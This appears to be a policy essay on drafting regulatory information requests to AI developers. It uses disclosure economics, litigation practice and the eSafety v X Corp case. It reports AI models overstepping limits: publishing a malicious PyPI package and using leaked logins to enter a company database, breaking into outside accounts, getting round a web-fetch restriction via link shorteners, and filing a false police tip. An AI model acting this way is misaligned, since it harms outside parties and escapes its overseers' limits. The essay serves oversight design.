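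If a regulator asks for only one case, the company can offer its mildest. Anthropic's four incidents show how much the cases can differ. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Both fit the description "a model gained unauthorised access to a real system". If a regulator had asked for one such case, Anthropic could have reported only the model that stopped. It instead disclosed all four incidents and published the full Mythos 5 transcript.

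A drafter can limit this choice by raising the severity that the definition requires. Instead of asking for one occasion on which a model gained access, the agency could ask a short series of questions, each requiring one case or a nil return:

- Has a model gained access to a computer outside its test environment?
- Has a model copied, changed or deleted data there?
- Has a model used stolen login details to get further?
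- Has a model continued after recognising that the system was real?

Northfield could answer the question about access with a mild case, but would need one of its four severe cases to answer the question about copying data. The agency would learn how far the models had gone by reading a handful of descriptions. It would not learn how many cases there were at each level, or anything about kinds of severity the drafter had not thought of. Northfield would also have to do a separate search to support each "no".

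### Civil litigation and "each and every fact"

Nobody seems to have argued in print over whether regulators should ask AI developers to list every case or to give just one. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum's warning that broad definitions make important reports hard to find, but that warning is about what should trigger a report. American civil courts have long dealt with a similar question.

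In a civil lawsuit, each side can send the other written questions, called interrogatories, to be answered under oath. Lawyers often ask for "each and every fact" that supports a claim or defence, but courts often refuse to enforce such questions as written. In *Santillan v. Verizon Connect Inc* (2022), a federal court in California quoted a rule from *Hiskett*, a 1998 Kansas decision. Under that rule, courts will generally find these questions "overly broad and unduly burdensome on their face", but a party may ask for the "principal or material" facts.

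Some courts forbid or discourage questions that demand every fact. A local rule of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon forbids asking an opponent to "state all facts" behind a claim. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida advises lawyers that questions designed to force an exhaustive list of information are generally improper. In *Cobb, Crystal vs. Setzer, Ridvan et al* (March 2026), a New York state court considered twenty questions that demanded "each and every fact" and found the objections to them "entirely correct".

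A judge can also narrow a question and still require an answer. In *Bituminous Casualty Corporation v. Scottsdale Insurance Company et al*, the court narrowed a demand for "any and all facts" to the material or principal ones. The company had to answer no later than 30 days after the close of discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence.

Timing can also justify requiring a fuller answer. Chicago IP Litigation's *Contention interrogatories require complete specific answers by the close of discovery* (2006) describes a trademark case in which the defendant first gave vague answers and then pointed in general terms to the documents it had handed over. Because fact discovery had closed and the defendant had had its chance to investigate, the judge ordered complete answers that named specific people, documents and things.

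The courts' concern about burden also applies to AI developers. A demand for "all information about model misbehaviour" would have no limit, and a company could reasonably object to it. But a request for every occasion between two dates on which a model reached an outside computer is much narrower than a request for every fact. A company can search its logs for such occasions, count them, and tell when it has finished. The litigation rule therefore supports defining the subject tightly more than it supports asking for fewer cases.

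The courts' remedy works less well for regulators. A party asked for the principal facts behind its own claim has good reason to give its strongest ones, because it wants to win, but a developer asked for its principal safety incidents has reason to give the least serious ones. If a regulator borrows the phrase "principal or material", it should also say what makes an incident principal, for example the number of people affected or the amount of data copied, so that the developer is asked for its worst cases.

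Luria and Clabby, in a law review article, complain that lawyers draw interrogatories from a stock of ready-made questions and get back objections, vague answers and very little information. An agency that sends thirty developers the same general questionnaire risks the same result. The Florida court reminds lawyers that judges considering sanctions treat an evasive or incomplete answer as a failure to answer. A similar clause in an information request would stop a company from treating a vague paragraph as compliance.

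### Combining the forms

An agency does not have to choose one form for everything. A revised notice to Northfield could ask for cheap information about every case and expensive information about only a few:

> For each month from January to June 2026, Northfield AI shall state how many test runs it carried out, how many it monitored, and how many times a model (a) tried to reach a computer outside the test environment and failed, (b) reached one without copying, changing or deleting data, or (c) reached one and did any of those things. Northfield shall describe in full every occasion in (c) or, if there are more than ten, the ten that affected the most people. It shall also submit a numbered list of the occasions in (b). The agency will choose 20 of these at random, and Northfield shall describe them in full.

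The totals give the agency rates and trends, and show how much the detailed descriptions leave out. If Northfield reports 60 occasions in (c) and describes ten, the official knows there are 50 more to ask about. In the 200-case example, Northfield would report 196 occasions in (b) and four in (c), and the agency would read 24 full descriptions, including one for every severe case.

The weak point is that Northfield could hide its four severe cases by filing them under (b). The random sample guards against this, because all 200 cases would then be in (b) and a sample of 20 would include at least one of the four about 35% of the time, as before. To deter Northfield at those odds, the fine for a false answer would have to be about three times what the company hoped to gain by hiding the cases. A larger sample would allow a smaller fine. Northfield must also submit the numbered list before the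 agency picks the numbers, or it could drop an awkward case after learning that the agency had chosen it.

An agency can use a sample of this kind to check how a company has classified the cases it found, but can learn little from it about cases the company never found. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, which the company found by searching about 481 million transcripts. An official who drew a million of those transcripts at random would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of the seven. An agency checking for rare events that a company has missed does better to ask how the company searches, or to have an outsider repeat the search. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR, the research organisation that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, wide access to its transcripts for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

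Regulators can also combine the two approaches by asking for a complete list with one line per case, then choosing which cases to see in full. Officials then make the choice that a single-case request leaves to the company, and they can follow up unexpected patterns, such as the same contractor appearing in several lines. This is slower because it takes two rounds of questions. It also fails if the one-line entries omit the facts officials need to spot cases worth following up, as the columns in the original Northfield notice did.

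For regular reports, regulators should ask for the number of cases and full descriptions of a few, because the totals stay comparable from one period to the next. In an investigation, officials do not yet know what they are looking for, so they should ask for a list of cases first and then request details on the ones they choose.

### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic released *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a voluntary report on "examples" of behaviour that it had seen in its own tests and day-to-day work. The report sorts them into four categories:

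- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get round a limit in the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages

In the best-known example, Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby. The page gave no description of a perpetrator, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false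 tip* (2026).

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The model had sent it 72 days earlier. The company told the police on 7 October.

A model had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The figures come from a State Department official quoted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic did not name the agencies in its report. The applications were incomplete, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026).

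Anthropic wrote that the cases "identified to date in these categories had minimal real-world impact". This claim covers only every case that the company had found by then and placed in one of the four categories. Anthropic said it did not name the organisations because they had asked it not to and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. Neither reason would justify leaving the names out of a confidential answer to a regulator.

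Suppose a regulator had instead demanded information about events up to 31 July. The table compares what four wordings of that demand would probably have produced with a deadline of 31 August, before Anthropic found the tip, or 9 October.

| Wording | Answer on 31 August | Answer on 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you aware of any occasion on which a model sent false information to a public authority?" | No | Yes, with the police tip or the May visa application |
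| "Describe one occasion on which a model took an unintended action on an outside website." | Whichever known case the company preferred | The same, perhaps a model using a link shortener |
| "Describe the three most harmful actions that models took on outside systems." | The break-ins disclosed on 30 July | Break-ins again, with no mention of the tip |
| "Search the logs of every run with internet access, and list each form that a model submitted to a public authority." | The police tip and the May visa application, if the search worked | The same |

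Even an honest answer to the worst-cases request would have left out the October cases. Anthropic considered them much less severe than its earlier break-ins, which would have filled all three places. A regulator interested in false reports to public bodies would have had to ask for the worst cases of that kind. A random sample would have been little better. If the company had listed 10,000 unintended actions and the regulator had drawn 100, there would have been a 1% chance of drawing the tip.

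How a request defines a case matters as much as how many cases it asks for. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude's instructions in the Philadelphia test prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms. A request for every occasion on which a model disobeyed its instructions might therefore have missed the false tip to the police, depending on whether Anthropic considered it destructive. A request about unauthorised access could have missed both the tip and the visa applications, because the forms were open to the public. A request for "each form that a model submitted to a public authority" avoids these arguments, because a company can check its logs for such forms without deciding what the model was allowed to do.

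The White House responded on the day of the report with a much looser demand. According to Curi and colleagues, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional", but did not say what the penalty would be. The published statement does not define an incident or set a minimum severity. Read literally, it would require companies to send in tens of thousands of cases at once. In practice, each company will have to decide for itself which cases the White House meant. Requiring immediate disclosure would not have brought the false tip to light before 28 September either, because the company had not found it before then.

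Regular reporting would help only if the intervals were short. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. Its August report covered events up to 15 July (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*), three days before Claude sent the tip. On that schedule, the tip might not have appeared until the following winter.

Under a monthly duty to search the logs and list every form sent to a public authority, Anthropic would have found these incidents sooner. A report on July, due in August, would have included the police tip at least four weeks before Anthropic found it. A report on May, due in June, would have included the first visa application, and Anthropic would have had at least a month to fix the problem before a model submitted the other 19 in August.

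## What can be inferred when the company chooses the evidence

When a request lets a company choose which case to report, an official can learn from the choice. Suppose Northfield may describe any one of its break-ins. If it describes one in which the model copied private data, the official can reasonably conclude that it had no milder one to report. If it describes a harmless one, the official learns only that it had at least one harmless break-in. Economists use the term "selective disclosure" for revealing true information chosen because it looks favourable.

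Most economic models of selective disclosure concern voluntary statements, such as what a seller tells a buyer. They also apply to compulsory requests that leave the firm some choice. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) point out in *Complex Disclosure* that a firm required to disclose can often still choose the content or the format.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and a paper by Sanford Grossman from the same year showed that a company free to stay silent may end up revealing everything, because a sensible reader treats silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling.

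Imagine ten companies, each with a different safety score from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). Each can publish its score or say nothing. If all ten say nothing, a reader will assume that each has the average score, 5.5. The companies scoring 6 to 10 would look better if they published, so they do. The average among the silent companies is then 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. That average falls to 2, then to 1.5, until only the company with a score of 1 has no reason to publish.

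In symbols, let v be a company's score and s the reader's estimate for a silent company. Every company with v above s gains by publishing. The reader's estimate must therefore equal the average among the rest:

s = E(v | v ≤ s)

The average of a group of scores can equal the highest score only if all the scores are the same, so s must be the lowest possible score.

The result depends on several assumptions:

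- The company has the information, and the reader knows that it does.
- The company can leave things out but cannot lie, because the reader can verify whatever it shows.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The company always wants the reader to think as well of it as possible, and the reader knows this.
- The reader understands the evidence and draws the right conclusion when some is missing.

### When the company may have nothing to show

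Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if the reader cannot tell whether the company has any information. A company with a bad score can then stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) lists this uncertainty among the standard reasons why full disclosure fails, along with the cost of disclosing.

Suppose a company has a test score with probability λ, and that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Companies that score below some threshold t keep quiet. The silent group then consists of companies with no score, whose average quality is 1/2, and companies hiding a score below t, whose average is t/2. A company scoring exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so t is also the reader's estimate for the silent group:

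t = [(1−λ)/2 + λt²/2] / [(1−λ) + λt]

The solution is t = √(1−λ) / (1 + √(1−λ)). On a scale of 0 to 100, it gives these thresholds:

| Chance that a company has a score | Scores that companies hide |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |

Even if only one company in a hundred has no score, the companies with the worst 9% of scores can withhold them and pass as untested. A regulator can address this by asking both whether the company ran the test and what the result was. A company that withholds its result must then either admit that it has one or lie. For incidents, a nil return has the same effect if the company must state that it found none and describe how it searched.

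A penalty for withholding should also discourage silence, but a drafter should not assume that doubling the fine will produce more disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who owes buyers damages if they later discover that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. The seller's decisions respond to the severity of the liability in ways that Dye calls surprising.

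### How much choice to allow

In the unravelling model, a company can reveal everything if it wants to. But a regulator with limited staff may have to accept only part of the evidence, and then has to decide who selects that part. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) model an informed party that can prove some of what it knows but not all of it. They show that, in certain circumstances, rules limiting what the party may choose from make its disclosures more informative and lead to better decisions.

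Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, give one way to write the problem in symbols. The company's evidence is a list x = (x₁, …, xₙ), in which each item is 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The reader wants to approve the company only if the number of good items, Σxₖ, exceeds a threshold b. The rule-maker decides which items will persuade the reader.

A simple case shows why the amount of choice matters. A company has n independent test results, each good or bad with probability 1/2, and must truthfully reveal one. The reader uses it to estimate how many of the n results are good. The variance of that estimate measures how much the reader learns. It is zero if the reader would make the same estimate whatever the company showed, and n/4 if the reader saw every result.

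If the regulator names the test, the estimate rises by half a result when the test is good and falls by half a result when it is bad. The variance of this change is 0.25 for any n.

If the company chooses, it shows a good result whenever it has one. Assume that it picks at random among its good results, so that the reader learns nothing from which one it shows. Write m = n/2 for the expected number of good results and p = 2^(−n) for the chance that all of them are bad. A reader who sees a bad result knows that there are no good ones, so the estimate is 0. A reader who sees a good result raises the estimate slightly, from m to m/(1−p). The variance is:

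(1−p) × [m/(1−p)]² − m² = m²p/(1−p)

| Number of tests | Regulator names the test | Company chooses | Reader sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.25 | Under 0.0001 | 5.00 |

With two to four tests, the reader learns more when the company chooses which result to show than when the regulator names the test. If a company with two results shows a bad one, the reader can infer that the other is bad too. The reader could not infer this if the regulator had named the test. With five or more tests, the company almost always has a good result to show, so the reader learns less than from a named test.

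A regulator can also name two tests and let the company pick between them. The variance is then 0.33, however many other tests there are. This is better than naming one test or letting the company choose freely among three or more. Fishman and Hagerty's title refers to an optimal amount of discretion, which in this example is a choice of two tests.

AI developers have far more than five results. For a developer with 200, the variance under free choice is about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁷, so the regulator can be practically certain that the result will be good before seeing it. Asking for more results hardly helps if the company still chooses them, because 200 coin-flip results will practically always include 20 good ones. If the regulator names the 20, the variance is 5 out of a possible 50, so the reader learns a tenth of what there is to learn.

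Real safety failures are much rarer than one in two, so the direction of the choice matters. Suppose each of the 200 results has a 0.5% chance of being bad, so the company expects one bad result in all, and the regulator reads only one result. A named test then gives a variance of only 0.005 out of a possible 0.995, and free choice still gives almost none. But if the company must show a bad result whenever it has one, as in a worst-cases request for a single case, the variance is 0.58.

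Selection affects graded scores differently from pass-or-fail results. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, found that selection can make evidence more informative if the reader expects it and the errors are normally distributed. Say each test measures a model's safety with a typical error of one point. The best of ten scores will be about 1.54 points too high on average, but a reader who expects this can subtract it. The remaining error is typically about 0.59 of a point, compared with one point for a single test picked by the regulator.

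The correction works only if the reader knows how many tests the company ran. If it ran 100 and published the best, the score will be about 2.51 points too high, and a reader who subtracts only 1.54 will overrate the model by almost a point. Regulators who request a developer's best score, or "representative" scores, should therefore also ask how many tests it ran.

### Checking part of a claim

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the company makes a claim about all its evidence, and the reader can then check only one part. One of their examples is an employer who has time to interview only one of a job applicant's two previous employers. They write a problem as (X, A, p), where X is the set of possible combinations of evidence, A is the set of combinations that deserve approval, and p gives the probability of each combination in X. The company wants approval whatever its evidence is. The reader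 commits to a rule for what to check and when to approve, and wants the rule that produces the fewest wrong decisions.

No rule can avoid mistakes altogether. Take two tests, and suppose that only a company with good results on both deserves approval. Write μ for the chance that the reader makes the wrong decision about a company with given results. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that under any rule:

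μ(good, good) + μ(good, bad) + μ(bad, good) ≥ 1

This is called the L-principle. A company with only one good result can make the same claim as a company with two, and the reader will catch it only by checking the bad test. If the reader always checks the first test, a company that did well only on that test is wrongly approved. Choosing the test at random spreads the errors between the two undeserving companies but does not reduce their sum. With two tests, the best rule never has an error rate above one third, whichever combinations of results deserve approval.

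The best rule sometimes leaves the choice of evidence to the company. Suppose two scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the company deserves approval if they add up to at least 1. If the reader ignores what the company says, checks the first score, and approves at 1/2 or above, a quarter of decisions will be wrong. If the company claims to deserve approval and the reader checks one of its scores at random, the error rate is again a quarter. But if the company may choose which score to show and needs at least 2/3 for approval, the error rate drops to a sixth. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule does better.

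A random check is best when there are three pass-or-fail tests, the company deserves approval if it passes at least two, and all eight combinations of results are equally likely.

| Rule for approval | Expected wrong decisions in the eight combinations |
|---|---|
| The company shows any one good result | 3 |
| The test that the regulator named is good | 2 |
| The company shows a good result on test 1 or test 2 | 2 |
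| The company names two tests as good, and the regulator confirms one of them at random | 1.5 |

Free choice does worst because every company with a single good result passes. The random check halves that error because such a company has to include a bad test among those it names, and the regulator will pick that test half the time. The check works because the company commits to a claim before it knows what the regulator will check. Northfield does this when it submits a numbered list and the agency then draws cases from it.

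The companies in this model lose nothing by lying. A company with one good result may as well claim two, because at worst it gets the rejection it would have received anyway. A regulator that can fine a company for a false claim should have lower error rates than these.

### Whether readers allow for what is missing

These calculations all assume that the reader reasons correctly about the company's motives. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this. One player saw a secret number and decided whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. The first player could withhold the number but could not report a false one. In theory, the first player should reveal every number except possibly the lowest.

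Players instead revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. The players who withheld low numbers had, on average, predicted the guessers' reactions accurately, and were right to expect that withholding would benefit them.

Farina and Leccese used a similar game with numbers from 1 to 5 and found that behaviour can fall far short of the theory. Players who drew a 1 or a 2 revealed it only 16.5% of the time. After silence, the guesses were close to 3, the average of all five numbers, as if silence carried no information.

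In a second version, each player had two numbers and could reveal both, one or neither. Players revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, double the earlier rate. They expected guessers to be suspicious of anyone who revealed one number and hid the other, but the guessers' estimates of hidden numbers hardly changed. This is a modest argument for regulators to use a form on which blanks are easy to see, because companies may fill them in for fear of looking suspicious. That fear could fade if companies learned that officials did not react to blanks.

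Jin and colleagues report that when players learn the true number after every round, disclosure eventually approaches what the theory predicts. Regulators rarely get such feedback. They may wait years to find out what a company left out of a report, if they ever do.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, ran the experiment closest to a request for a few cases out of many. One player tried to influence another by showing true evidence selected from a larger pool. The theory's main predictions held, and the results suggest that selection matters more than concealment. This is a problem for regulators because an official can see a blank answer and follow it up, but a well-chosen case looks like a complete answer.

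### Complicated answers

A company that has to reveal the truth can still make it hard to find. Jin and colleagues tested this in *Complex Disclosure* with 294 people, none older than 25, who each played 30 rounds of a game and switched at random between two roles. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could have a computer break it into as many as 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The other player had 60 seconds to guess the secret number.

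The players used complex reports to hide bad news. More than 72% of those with a secret number of 1 or 2 chose a report of at least 15 numbers, while more than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 chose five numbers or fewer. If guessers had followed the logic of unravelling, they would have assumed that every long report hid a 1, and players with higher numbers would have had no reason to write long reports.

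When the report was long, guesses were too high, averaging 4.2 when the true number averaged 3.7. Yet when the same people were asked afterwards how others had played, their answers implied a guess of about 2.5. They knew that a long report usually meant bad news but were overconfident in their arithmetic. In a separate test, 34% of participants correctly added up four sets of 20 numbers, while 42% thought they had. On average, guessers earned about 30% less than they would have if the theory had held.

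Unlike the bias about silence, this one did not disappear with feedback. Guessers improved over the 30 rounds, but long reports remained profitable for players with low numbers. The 2018 version of *Complex Disclosure* attributed the mistakes to overconfidence. The version published in 2022 leaves open whether guessers were overconfident or did not understand why players chose long reports.

The experiment probably overstates the problem for data in a standard table, because an agency could have software add up 20 numbers without error. The problem may be worse than the experiment suggests when developers report in prose. A developer can describe a break-in as "anomalous egress from the evaluation harness during an agentic task", which is accurate but would mean little to an official outside the field.

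Forbidding vague answers can lead companies to disclose less if they are free not to answer. In an experiment reported in *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), players used vague statements to fool less sophisticated readers. Requiring precision made the statements easier to interpret but led to fewer disclosures. A regulator can avoid this trade-off by requiring companies to answer, and to do so precisely.

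Fishman and Hagerty (2003) give a related reason for mandatory disclosure. If too few customers can understand a disclosure, a company may have no incentive to make it voluntarily, and requiring it can then make at least some customers better off. They expect mandatory rules to be most common for information that is hard to understand, as most evidence about AI safety is.

### Where the models fit AI developers badly

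In these models, companies want only to look good. If that were Anthropic's only motive, it would have kept quiet about its worst break-in, but it disclosed all four. It may have expected the victims to speak up or wanted a reputation for candour. Some developers want stricter rules for the whole industry, which could be another reason to disclose. A developer may also gain from reporting a dangerous capability, because customers might pay more for a model that can break into computers. An official therefore cannot assume that the reported case is the mildest one.

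**What the company knows.** In the models, the company has a fixed set of evidence and has already read it. A developer has logs, but learns what they contain only by searching them. Anthropic did not mention its fourth break-in in July because it had not yet found it, so it would have been a mistake to read that silence as concealment. Dye's model comes closest to this situation, but in the version above, whether the company has information depends on chance rather than on how hard it chooses to look, as it does for a developer.

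In these models, the reader can verify whatever the company shows. An official can confirm that a developer reported a test result, but usually cannot repeat the test. A good result may also reflect an easy test. If the developer can choose the test as well as which results to report, it has more room for selection than the formula for n results accounts for.

Test results for one model tend to rise and fall together because they come from the same model and often the same test environment. As a result, the regulator learns even less when the developer chooses which results to show. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model gets a bad result on one test in ten and an unsafe model on nine in ten. If the regulator names one test and the result is bad, the probability that the model is unsafe rises from 50% to 90%. If the developer instead chooses from 200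 results, it will almost certainly have a good one to show whether the model is safe or unsafe, so the probability stays at 50%.

The n-results example treats all bad results as equally severe, so a company with 199 good results and one bad one has an excellent record. If the bad result is a model that copied itself to an outside computer, it will matter far more to a regulator than the 199 good ones.

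## How wording and answer format change the replies

A company that cannot choose which case to report can still choose how to interpret the question. A developer required to explain how it keeps its models under control can describe its policies at length and leave out the times they failed. Experiments with individuals give some idea of how much wording affects answers, and Australian and American regulators have since sent long questionnaires to technology companies.

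### Asking as if there is a problem

Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, compared three ways of asking about something that the other person would rather not reveal. In one experiment, 219 people played the seller of a used iPod in an online chat and earned 5% of the selling price. All of them knew that the iPod had frozen twice and lost its music. Software posing as the buyer put one of three questions to each seller:

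- "What can you tell me about it?"
- "It doesn't have any problems, does it?"
- "What problems does it have?"

Only 8% of sellers mentioned the freezing when asked the general question, compared with 61% when the buyer assumed there was no problem and 89% when the buyer assumed there was one.

In a face-to-face version, 101 people played a hiring manager and earned an extra dollar if a job candidate accepted their offer. They had read that staff were still complaining about the company's culture after a lawsuit. The candidates, who worked for the researchers, all said they knew the company had had some trouble. When candidates then asked a general question about the current culture, 12% of managers admitted to the complaints, compared with all of them when candidates asked how many major complaints there had been since the lawsuit. Managers who were asked the general question mostly gave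 good news, mentioning an average of almost two of three minor perks, such as free coffee and "Casual Jeans Fridays".

| Experiment | General question | Assumes no problem | Assumes a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of an iPod | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |
| Job meeting | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Online survey about three bad habits at work | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Online survey, personal email or social media at work | 1.1% | 6.8% | 29.7% |
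| Online survey, gaming at work | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

The survey percentages are lower partly because many participants had nothing to admit, whereas every seller and manager did.

Minson and colleagues think people use a question to judge the person asking it. Sellers rated the buyer as better informed and more assertive when the buyer asked what problems the iPod had, and these ratings statistically explained part of the difference in honesty. The managers rated their own honesty about equally whichever question they had answered. An executive who leaves out bad news in reply to a general question may therefore sign the answer without feeling dishonest.

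Questions that assume a problem exists have a drawback when the problem is rare. Participants thought less of an interviewer who suggested that they played online games at work, and hardly any of them admitted to it.

The experiments did not test the wording a regulator would probably try first, a neutral question about a specific problem, such as "Have there been any complaints since the lawsuit?" They show that a question should name the problem and should not suggest that the answer should be no. They do not show how much a regulator would gain by assuming the problem exists instead of asking neutrally whether it does.

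### A separate answer for every item

A regulator that wants to know which of ten safeguards a developer uses can ask it to tick all that apply or to answer yes or no for each. *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (Smyth, Dillman and colleagues, 2006) reports 16 comparisons of these formats in surveys of students at Washington State University. Students selected an average of 4.1 options per question in the tick-box format and 5.0 in the yes-or-no format, which took them about two and a half times as long. An unticked box is hard to interpret because the option may not apply, or the person may be undecided or may have overlooked it.

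More yes answers are not necessarily more accurate ones. To test accuracy, Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, asked 4,581 American adults about unpleasant experiences, which people are more likely to conceal than to invent. Reported rates averaged eight percentage points higher when respondents answered yes or no to each item than when they ticked boxes on a list. For example, 52% of those answering yes or no said that a mechanic or home repairman had overcharged them, compared with 36% of those given the list. In a similar YouGov test, which included one item with a known answer, 99% of Americans said they had tried water when asked about each drink separately, but only 93% ticked it on a list.

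A British experiment found much larger differences, but also a reason to distrust some of them. In *Revisiting “yes/no” versus “check all that apply”*, Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues (2015) found that the yes-or-no format raised agreement by an average of 25 points for ways to reduce poverty and 23 points for things people liked about their neighbourhood. Interviews with 37 participants about how they had arrived at their answers showed that almost all the careless answers were yeses, and that people torn between yes and no also tended to choose yes.

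The effect can also be small. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports a difference of 0.05 percentage points between the select-all and yes-or-no formats when the yes-or-no items were in a grid, and 3.1 points in another survey that asked each item as a separate question.

### From individuals to company lawyers

The eight-point and 25-point differences in these experiments do not indicate how much more a company would disclose. The participants had no lawyers, whereas a company has weeks to answer and several people reading each item. It should therefore overlook fewer items than a student filling in a web form, and it is unlikely to say yes carelessly when a yes would admit a failure.

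The case for requiring a yes or no is even stronger for companies, but for a different reason. A lawyer may leave a box empty on purpose to avoid asserting anything, because the regulator can punish the company for a false "no".

The findings about questions that assume a problem probably carry over better, because lawyers also try to work out what a regulator already knows. If a developer suspects that the agency has heard from a victim or a former employee, it has good reason to answer fully. Minson and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Hanmer, Banks and White in which people admitted more often to not having voted if they believed the researchers would check. An agency can lead developers to expect checks by asking about details that only an informed person would know, provided it does sometimes check.

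A direct question may also lead people to lie instead of leaving out the truth. In a 1999 study by Schweitzer and Croson, which Minson and colleagues also discuss, people who imagined facing a direct question were less likely to omit the truth but more likely to say something false. This is usually a good trade for a regulator, which can punish a false answer but can do little when a company omits something nobody asked about.

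Regulators can avoid sounding accusatory by asking for a number. "How many times did a model leave its test environment?" implies that it may have happened, but a company with no such cases can answer "zero". "Why did your models leave their test environment?" is riskier because the company can dispute the premise and skip the rest.

### eSafety v X Corp

On 22 February 2023, Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, sent compulsory notices to Twitter, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord about how they dealt with child sexual exploitation and abuse. Twitter had 35 days to answer 31 questions. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), each question typically had one part requiring a yes, a no or a number, followed by parts requiring an explanation. Twitter merged into X Corp in March, and X sent its answers on the day of the deadline.

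X had not properly answered 14 of the 31 questions, according to eSafety's *Service provider notification in relation to contravention of section 57* (2023). It left some boxes blank and gave incomplete or inaccurate answers in others. The gaps concerned basic facts, such as which tools X used to detect child sexual exploitation and how long it took to respond to reports of it (eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*). eSafety could not tell from an empty box whether X had no such tool, did not know or preferred not to say.

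A company can reply to a yes-or-no question without answering yes or no, as X did when eSafety (2024) asked whether Twitter had measures to detect livestreamed child abuse. X replied: "We no longer have livestream video following the discontinuation of the Periscope app." The reply does not include the date livestreaming ended, although the notice covered 24 January 2022 to 31 January 2023. A drafter could prevent this by first asking the company to list every feature that carried live video during the period, with start and end dates, and then asking about detection for each one.

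eSafety sent follow-up questions on 6 April, and X answered them on 5 May. Many of the new answers made it evident that X had held the information all along and could have provided it the first time.

Australian law requires a company to comply with a notice only "to the extent that the person is capable of doing so". This protects a company that does not have the information, but outsiders can seldom tell what a company is capable of answering. The judge, Michael Wheelahan, noted that the issue could have led to extensive argument. X's follow-up answers gave eSafety good evidence that it could have answered earlier, since a company that can supply a fact in May could probably have supplied it in March. X eventually admitted that it had been capable of answering, so the court did not have to decide how hard a company must look for information before it can say that it is unable to answer.

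Follow-up questions produced the missing information just over ten weeks after the original notice, but the court penalty came more than three years after it. X did not pay eSafety's 2023 fine of A$610,500 and asked a court to review it. eSafety began civil penalty proceedings, and X argued unsuccessfully that it did not have to comply with a notice addressed to Twitter. On 21 May 2026 the court ordered X to pay a penalty of A$650,000, close to the maximum of A$687,500, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. Both sides had agreed to the amounts.

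The numbered format also made the breach easy to define. The court's order lists five parts that X did not answer at all, such as 14(b) and 19(a), and the parts it answered only partly. If eSafety had asked one open question about child protection, X could have argued that any relevant paragraph was an answer.

### Google's generic answers

Google answered the same round of questions, but eSafety formally warned it for giving generic replies to specific questions and combined information where eSafety had asked about individual services. eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2023) concludes that Google could have answered properly. According to ChannelNews' *Australia Fines X $600,000*, Google maintained that the warning concerned only a small number of its 43 answers.

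A single answer covering several services can hide differences between them. eSafety found that Google used technology to detect grooming on YouTube but not on Meet, Chat, Gmail or Messages. The answer "Google uses technology to detect grooming" would have been true of the company but misleading about the other four services. A form with one row for each service prevents such an answer, or at least makes it easy to spot.

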